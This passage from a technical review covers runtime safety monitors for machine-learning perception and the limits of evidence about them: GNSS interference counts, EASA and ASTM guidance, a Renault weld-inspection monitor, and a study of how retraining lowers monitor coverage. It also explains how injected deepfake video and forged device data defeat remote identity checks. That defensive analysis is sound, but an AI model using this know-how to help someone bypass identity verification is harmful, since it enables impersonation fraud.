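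There is also a gap at sea between the interference that ships report and the disruption that monitoring records. UKMTO, a British office that exchanges security information with merchant ships, covers waters that include the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) lists 618 interference reports from ships between January and late August 2026, 24 of them in the last 30 days. It also lists 26,358 anomalies in ships' broadcast positions in the final week. One ship can produce many anomalies, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. But gCaptain reports that another maritime centre counted more than 600 disruption events in one day in March, about as many as the reports UKMTO received in eight months.

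UKMTO does not present its reports as a complete count. In December 2025, UKMTO (2025) said it had received only one direct report since November 6, although measured interference continued around Port Sudan. It attributed the lack of reports to ships not complying with its request for them. Reports in August 2026 were also below their March peak, which UKMTO takes as a sign that physical attacks had become a greater concern than interference. There may also have been fewer ships to report interference, since detected traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was about 90 percent below its pre-conflict level and had been falling since late June.

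Automatic counts miss a different group of cases, those in which the false position is plausible. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* describes about 1,100 affected ships, some of which appeared to be at airports or on top of a nuclear power plant. Those positions are obviously false, but a ship that appears 500 metres from its true position, still at sea and moving at a normal speed, may not be counted.

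EASA looks for jamming in the data that aircraft broadcast about the quality of their own positions. The scale runs from 0 (uncertain by more than 20 nautical miles) to 11 (within 7.5 metres). Values below 7 from several aircraft in one area, after a long period of good values, indicate possible jamming. This method would not catch a spoofed aircraft that broadcasts a high value with a false position. The A319 similarly indicated high accuracy while it was miles off course. A common, validated picture of interference across Europe was still one of the aims of the joint action plan that EASA (2026) announced in March with the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

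All these counts are therefore biased towards attacks that people or systems detected. They are good evidence that interference is common and of where it is concentrated, but they cannot be used to calculate a monitor's true positive rate because nobody knows how many attacks took place.

### A false face in place of the camera

Banks and other companies often let people prove their identity from home. The applicant photographs an identity document and records a short video of their face. A neural network turns the face in the video and the face on the document into two lists of numbers, and the system accepts the match if the lists are similar enough. Other software checks that the video is sharp, well lit and shows the whole face.

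A presentation attack shows the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or another screen. Companies use presentation attack detection to look for signs such as the edge of the paper or the pattern of a screen's pixels. An injection attack bypasses the camera. ID Tech's *New Standard Introduced for Assessing Biometric Injection Attacks* explains that attackers often use a virtual camera, which is software that imitates a camera, or a program that imitates a smartphone.

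Suppose an attacker generates a video from a victim's photographs and injects it. The face match succeeds because the face resembles the victim's, and the quality check succeeds because the attacker can make the video sharp and well lit. The video contains no paper edge or photographed screen because no camera filmed one. As with a forged LiDAR scan, each model's output can be correct for the data it receives, but the data do not come from a person in front of the phone. NHIMG's *CEN/TS 18099 exposes the biometric injection validation gap* warns that a system can pass tests for presentation attacks and still accept injected video.

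Device integrity checks examine the path the video took. The company's server asks the phone for a signed statement that the app is unaltered and running on a genuine phone, and the app can check whether the video comes from the built-in camera. If this works, the attacker has to show the false face to a real camera, where presentation attack detection might catch it. Device integrity is harder to check in a web browser on a laptop, and an attacker who fully controls a phone may be able to make it report that nothing is wrong.

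In a timed challenge, the server picks a random action for the user to perform right away. With three head movements, each in one of four directions, there are 64 possible sequences, so an old recording has a 1 in 64 chance of matching. If the server allows 20 attempts with a new sequence each time, the chance of at least one match rises to 27 percent. A live face swap is a stronger attack because the attacker makes the requested movements while software replaces the face in each frame. The swap may add about a tenth of a second, which is hard to distinguish from a person's reaction time. The app can instead flash random colours on the screen and check for their reflection on the face. A real face reflects the light at once, so the server can set a much tighter time limit.

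Motion sensors provide evidence from outside the image. A hand-held phone shakes slightly, and its gyroscope measures the rotation. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a rotation of 1 degree should shift a distant background by about 17 pixels. An injected video will usually shift differently or not at all. The app can compare the measured rotation with the shift in the video over several seconds, but an attacker who controls the sensor readings can calculate values that fit the video.

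The table sets out what each check could catch. It follows from how the checks work rather than from measured detection rates.

| Attack | Presentation attack detection | Device integrity | Timed challenge | Motion sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph in front of the camera | Can catch it | Misses it | Can catch it | Usually miss it |
| Old recording through a virtual camera | Usually misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it |
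| Live face swap through a virtual camera | Usually misses it | Can catch it | Catches it only if it is slow | Can catch it |
| Live face swap with forged device and sensor data | Usually misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if it is slow | Miss it |

The last row describes a common-cause failure. An attacker with full control of the phone defeats both the device check and the motion check, so a company that counts them as independent layers overestimates its protection. The best remaining defence is a challenge with a tight time limit, because the server chooses the challenge and measures the response, but faster face-swapping software will weaken this defence.

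### Vendors' counts and the European specification

Much of the evidence that injection attacks are increasing comes from companies that sell protection against them, as ID Tech acknowledges. Even an honest count of blocked attacks is hard to interpret. If a company blocked 1,000 injected videos one year and 2,000 the next, attacks may have doubled, or there may have been 2,500 attacks in both years while the company's detector improved from catching 40 percent to 80 percent. The count would fall if attackers learned to evade the detector, even though the danger would have grown.

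A test avoids this problem because the testers know how many false videos they injected. The first European specification for such tests is CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved it in October 2024 and published it for provisional use, with an initial validity of three years. According to the British listing, BSI's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the specification covers definitions and gives guidance on detection systems, reducing risk and designing a test plan. It provides a method for testing products but does not include test results.

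According to NHIMG, the specification separates the attack method, which is how the attacker delivers the false data (such as a virtual camera), from the attack instrument, which is the false data itself (such as a synthetic video). A detector for synthetic images may catch a generated face but miss a genuine recording of the victim sent through the same virtual camera. A device check might catch both but miss the same synthetic video if the attacker inserts it at a later point. Testing one combination of method and instrument therefore gives little assurance about the others.

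The CEN specification excludes false videos that a system rejects for poor quality. This is sensible, because a blurred fake that fails the ordinary quality check provides no evidence about the injection detector. The specification also excludes evaluating how well a product implements its cryptographic mechanisms. Signed statements from a phone depend on cryptography, so buyers need separate evidence that this part of a device integrity check is secure.

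An international counterpart may follow. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) records a proposal by the French standards body AFNOR, and national members could vote on it until December 24, 2024.

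## Reviews, industrial practice and safety standards

Companies that buy injection attack detectors can now refer to a published test method, but engineers choosing a monitor for the perception software of a car or drone have no common benchmark. Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers pick test data and measures to suit their own applications, so their results are hard to compare and sometimes conflict. When Ferreira and other researchers benchmarked several monitors in 2021, some did poorly despite good results in the original papers.

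### Two reviews of the field

Ferreira and colleagues organised their survey around the decisions a safety engineer has to make: which threats to address, what to require of the monitor, how to detect errors, how to react and how to evaluate the result. They give neither a search method nor a count of papers, so the survey is more useful for identifying problems than for judging how common they are. Most of the research they found concerns detection. In most studies the monitor only raises a flag, and the researchers do not examine what the system should do next.

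Ferreira and colleagues also found a gap between safety goals and monitor requirements. For a factory robot, engineers can turn "the robot must not hit a person" into a rule that compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. No such rule works for a car that must stop for pedestrians but only slow down for moving vehicles, because the laser cannot distinguish the two and raw pixel values do not show where a person is. The requirement therefore has to refer to the neural network's errors, only some of which are dangerous. The researchers suggest working out the speeds and distances at which an error could cause an accident, then building monitors for those situations. They know of no one who has tried this.

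Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed academic papers and practitioner sources such as company blogs, white papers and tool documentation. They searched six databases, taking only the first 200 results from Google, and found 9,147 records. Removing duplicates left 8,365, and reading titles and abstracts left 322. Following references and citations added 109. After reading these 431 works, they kept 136, classing 100 as formal literature and 36 as gray literature.

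Only 18 of the 136 works, or 13 percent, fall into the category for industrial evaluation. That category also includes surveys of practitioners, so the share that tested a monitor in a working business is probably lower. About 53 percent of the works report laboratory experiments, simulations or similar academic tests, and 24 percent propose a solution without a proper evaluation. Fifty-six works mention no limitations.

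Much of this literature concerns monitoring that is slower than rejecting single frames. A typical tool compares this week's data with last month's and shows the result on a dashboard. This can reveal a drop in accuracy over several days, but it cannot stop a car from acting on one false scan. Academic works cited safety violations as a motive more often than practitioner sources did (17 against 8 percent), and the figure for attacks on security or privacy was 5 percent or less in both. These shares do not describe all research on monitors, because Naveed and colleagues excluded language models and papers that only present a method for detecting OOD inputs or drifting data.

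One of their eight recommendations is a standard way to write monitoring requirements. Practitioners often decide what to monitor based on past incidents, intuition, or trial and error. This is a poor defence against spoofing, because a company that has never noticed an attack has no incident to learn from.

### A monitor with three time windows

In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) describe an industrial design from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with more than 40 partners, including Airbus, Renault and Thales. They note that a model with 99 percent accuracy still errs on one input in a hundred, but argue that one error rarely causes an accident, because engineers design critical systems so that no single fault can. They consider a persistent error more dangerous, because another part of the system may fail while it lasts.

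The monitor therefore checks the present, the near past and the near future. Suppose a network outputs a car's distance from the centre of its lane ten times a second, and engineers allow 1 metre to either side. The table gives an example for each window.

| Window | Recent readings (metres) | Reason for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.2, 0.3, 1.3 | The latest reading is outside the limit |
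| Near past | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | A car cannot move a metre sideways in a tenth of a second |
| Near future | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | The trend predicts 1.1 for the next reading |

Every reading in the last two rows is within the limit, so a monitor that checks only the present would accept them all. However, the near-past check has to wait for several readings, and the near-future check raises a false alarm if the car drifts to 0.8 metres and then straightens. One example of a near-past check is averaging the last 25 position readings, which slowed down the satellite drift attack described earlier.

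In the full design, each window can cover the model's inputs, internal states and outputs. A separate controller uses the model's output and the monitor's result to compute a "safe output". Another program stores operational data so that engineers can adjust the monitor later.

Kaakai and Raffi list five design principles, which the programme's industrial partners had collected:

1. The monitor should detect all anomalies while keeping false alarms to a minimum.
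2. Its sophistication should match how critical the monitored function is.
3. It should be "smart" enough to manage complexity and performance.
4. It should not share a dangerous cause of failure with the model.
5. It should not itself make the system unacceptably less safe or secure.

They do not explain the principles further. The first cannot be fully met where good and bad inputs overlap. The fourth, which rules out common-cause failures, matters most for spoofing.

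### The weld test

Kaakai and Raffi applied the design in a Renault plant that welds parts for rear axles. An inspector checks photographs of each weld for defects. Because almost all welds are sound, the inspector's attention may fade, so Renault developed a neural network to help. The network works well only within certain limits of brightness and blur. To find these limits, the researchers gradually altered images and noted where the network's performance dropped sharply. They then wrote simple rules that raise an alarm when an image falls outside the limits.

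LNE, a French testing laboratory and independent partner in the programme, evaluated the rules on 11,000 randomly selected images. It counted an alarm as correct if the image had a medium or strong disturbance, and as false if the disturbance was slight or absent. Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Disturbance | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
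| Vertical motion blur | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Too dark | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Too bright | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The recall is high, but between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false. That share could be far larger in a plant, because it depends on how many images have a disturbance. Kaakai and Raffi do not give that number for their tests. If half of the images in the vertical blur test were blurred, the rule would have rejected about 42 percent of the good images. At that rate, if only 1 percent of images in a plant were blurred, 98 percent of the alarms would be false.

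Kaakai and Raffi stress recall because missing a defective weld is worse than a false alarm. However, LNE scored the monitor on whether it detected disturbed images, not on whether it detected wrong verdicts about welds. If the network passes a cracked weld in a sharp, well-lit photograph and the monitor accepts the photograph, this counts as correct in the test. A recall of 1.00 therefore does not mean that the monitor catches all of the network's errors.

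The test also covered only the network's inputs and only the present window, as the other two windows were still in development in 2023. Monitoring the near past could be useful even though each weld is a separate part, because a single blurred photograph may be due to chance, but twenty in a row suggest a loose or dirty camera.

### What standards and guidance require

He and Schumann point out in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* that DO-178C, the main standard for flight software, covers only conventional programs. EASA is extending its own guidance in stages. It published a roadmap in May 2023, guidance on systems that assist or cooperate with people in March 2024, and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. EASA (2026) then released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement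 learning and operations with no person present. The agency accepted comments on the draft until August 12, 2026. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the November specifications and Issue 03 as proposals.

The conference paper lists questions that an authority might ask a manufacturer, including how it will detect and manage falling performance, drifting data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The authority might also ask where the system's operating domain ends and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk. It adds that having a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a workable way to override the system and recover. The paper sets no detection rate or reaction time.

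Two objectives in EASA's first guidance, from 2021, explain why a manufacturer might need a monitor. According to He and Schumann, the manufacturer has to decide whether it has enough evidence about how the model learned and how far people can explain its behaviour. If not, it may have to add other means of reducing the risk, and He and Schumann present their monitor as one of these. The manufacturer then has to prove more about the monitor to make up for what it cannot prove about the model.

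ASTM, an American standards organisation, covers the monitor directly in F3269, its standard on run-time assurance for aircraft. The 2017 edition, as He and Schumann describe it, applies the principle of the Simplex architecture to an AI component. The system treats the component's output as untrusted even when its inputs are trustworthy. The monitor is a conventional program that the manufacturer certifies separately, and the assured fallback may offer fewer functions than the AI component.

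He and Schumann adapted this design for a drone that steers along a runway by camera. Their version has two neural networks with different weaknesses. When the active network no longer meets the requirements, the monitor checks whether the other can take over, and it uses the fallback only if neither network is good enough. The switching has to avoid repeated jumps back and forth and abrupt changes that could damage the aircraft.

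For road vehicles, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI. Slides by Bondavalli (2024), which credit Burton at the University of York, list questions about how far it requires developers to reduce uncertainty, which safety measures they must quantify, and what values are acceptable. These questions were open in February 2024, so the slides do not show what the document now requires. Manufacturers need the answers, because a rule that a monitor must be "effective" gives them no way to decide whether a residual hazard of 0.105, which the runway monitors achieved, is acceptable.

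### How retraining changes a monitor's value

Certifying the monitor separately suggests a convenient calculation. If a controller creates dangerous situations at a known rate and the monitor resolves a known share of them, called its coverage, then

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

A company could then retrain the controller any number of times, remeasure only the first factor, and reuse the old coverage figure. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether this is valid.

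Researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it during training. The monitor was a conventional program that used LiDAR data to estimate the distance and speed of objects ahead and braked if a collision was close. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, continuing in each until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every drive with the monitor, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. They defined coverage as the share of crashes the monitor prevented.

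The table compares the second and fifth versions. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without monitor, versions 2 and 5 | Coverage, versions 2 and 5 | Crashes with monitor, versions 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 and 0.29 | 76% and 57% | 0.120 and 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 and 0.32 | 73% and 54% | 0.130 and 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 and 0.51 | 75% and 60% | 0.173 and 0.204 |
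| Twice both | 0.74 and 0.55 | 74% and 60% | 0.192 and 0.220 |

Version 5 clearly drove better than version 2 without the monitor, but with the monitor it crashed more often than version 2 at every level of traffic. Calculating version 5's crash rate with version 2's coverage gives an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels. The measured average was 0.174, 63 percent higher.

Suppose, for example, that the monitor stops 90 percent of easy hazards, such as a slow approach to a parked car, and 20 percent of hard ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

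| Controller | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Coverage | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| Fewer easy hazards | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
| Fewer easy and more hard hazards | 20 | 30 | 48% | 26 |

If retraining only removes hazards, coverage may fall but crashes cannot increase. The vehicle becomes less safe only if the retrained controller also creates more hazards that the monitor cannot handle. Version 5 must have done this, because it had more crashes per kilometre that the monitor failed to prevent.

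The experiment does not show how common the problem is. It followed one training run, and even version 5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres on its own. The researchers report no uncertainty ranges, and the 4 percent difference in normal traffic could be due to chance. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes.

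Retraining affects some monitors more directly. Boxes around a network's activations describe the old network, so engineers have to record new ones after retraining. The brightness limits in the Renault plant are the levels at which one particular network began to fail, and a new network may fail at different levels. Only a monitor that catches every dangerous situation would have the same coverage for every controller.

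### Where the requirements exceed the evidence

The required independence is easier to document than to achieve in operation. The weld monitor uses fixed rules, so it does not share flaws from the network's training, but it reads the same photograph, and an old picture of a sound weld would pass both checks. Terrosi and colleagues followed good practice by giving the monitor a different sensor from the controller, but the monitor's coverage still depended on the controller. A manufacturer can document that separate teams used separate sensors and code, but showing that the monitor and the component it checks fail independently requires joint tests, which must be very large if the required failure rate is low.

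Demonstrating coverage of the operating domain by testing every combination of conditions soon takes too long. In He and Schumann's simulator, one run down the runway takes about three minutes. Ten conditions with five settings each give almost 9.8 million combinations, or about 56 years of simulation on one computer. They therefore used a statistical model to choose the runs, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This saves a great deal of time, but the result depends on having included the right conditions. For example, one hand-made training set for the drone contained normal runs from the start of the runway but none in which the aircraft entered halfway along.

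The time available to react limits which monitors an engineer can use. Terrosi and colleagues simulated a car that could reach 50 kilometres an hour, or about 14 metres per second. At that speed, the car is 28 metres from a stationary obstacle two seconds before impact. It needs about 14 metres to stop with firm braking, which leaves about one second to detect the danger. A near-past check that needs ten readings at ten readings a second would use that entire second. Published detection rates are therefore of limited use unless they account for the delay before the alarm.

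There is even less evidence about fallbacks. Terrosi and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the car avoided the crash, so they tested detection and braking together. But their method excluded accidents that the monitor might cause, such as a car behind failing to stop in time, which they note happens frequently in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. A safety case for emergency braking would have to cover those accidents, as well as false alarms triggered by an attacker.

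The gap between certification work and spoofing research is widest for deliberate attacks. EASA's questions include cyber threats, but the certification white paper by Delseny and colleagues, whose contributors came from companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales, excludes cybersecurity. Attack experiments usually test only the perception software or a single monitor. Ferreira and colleagues write that certification requires engineers to establish how perception errors affect the safety of the entire system, which they call an unsolved problem.
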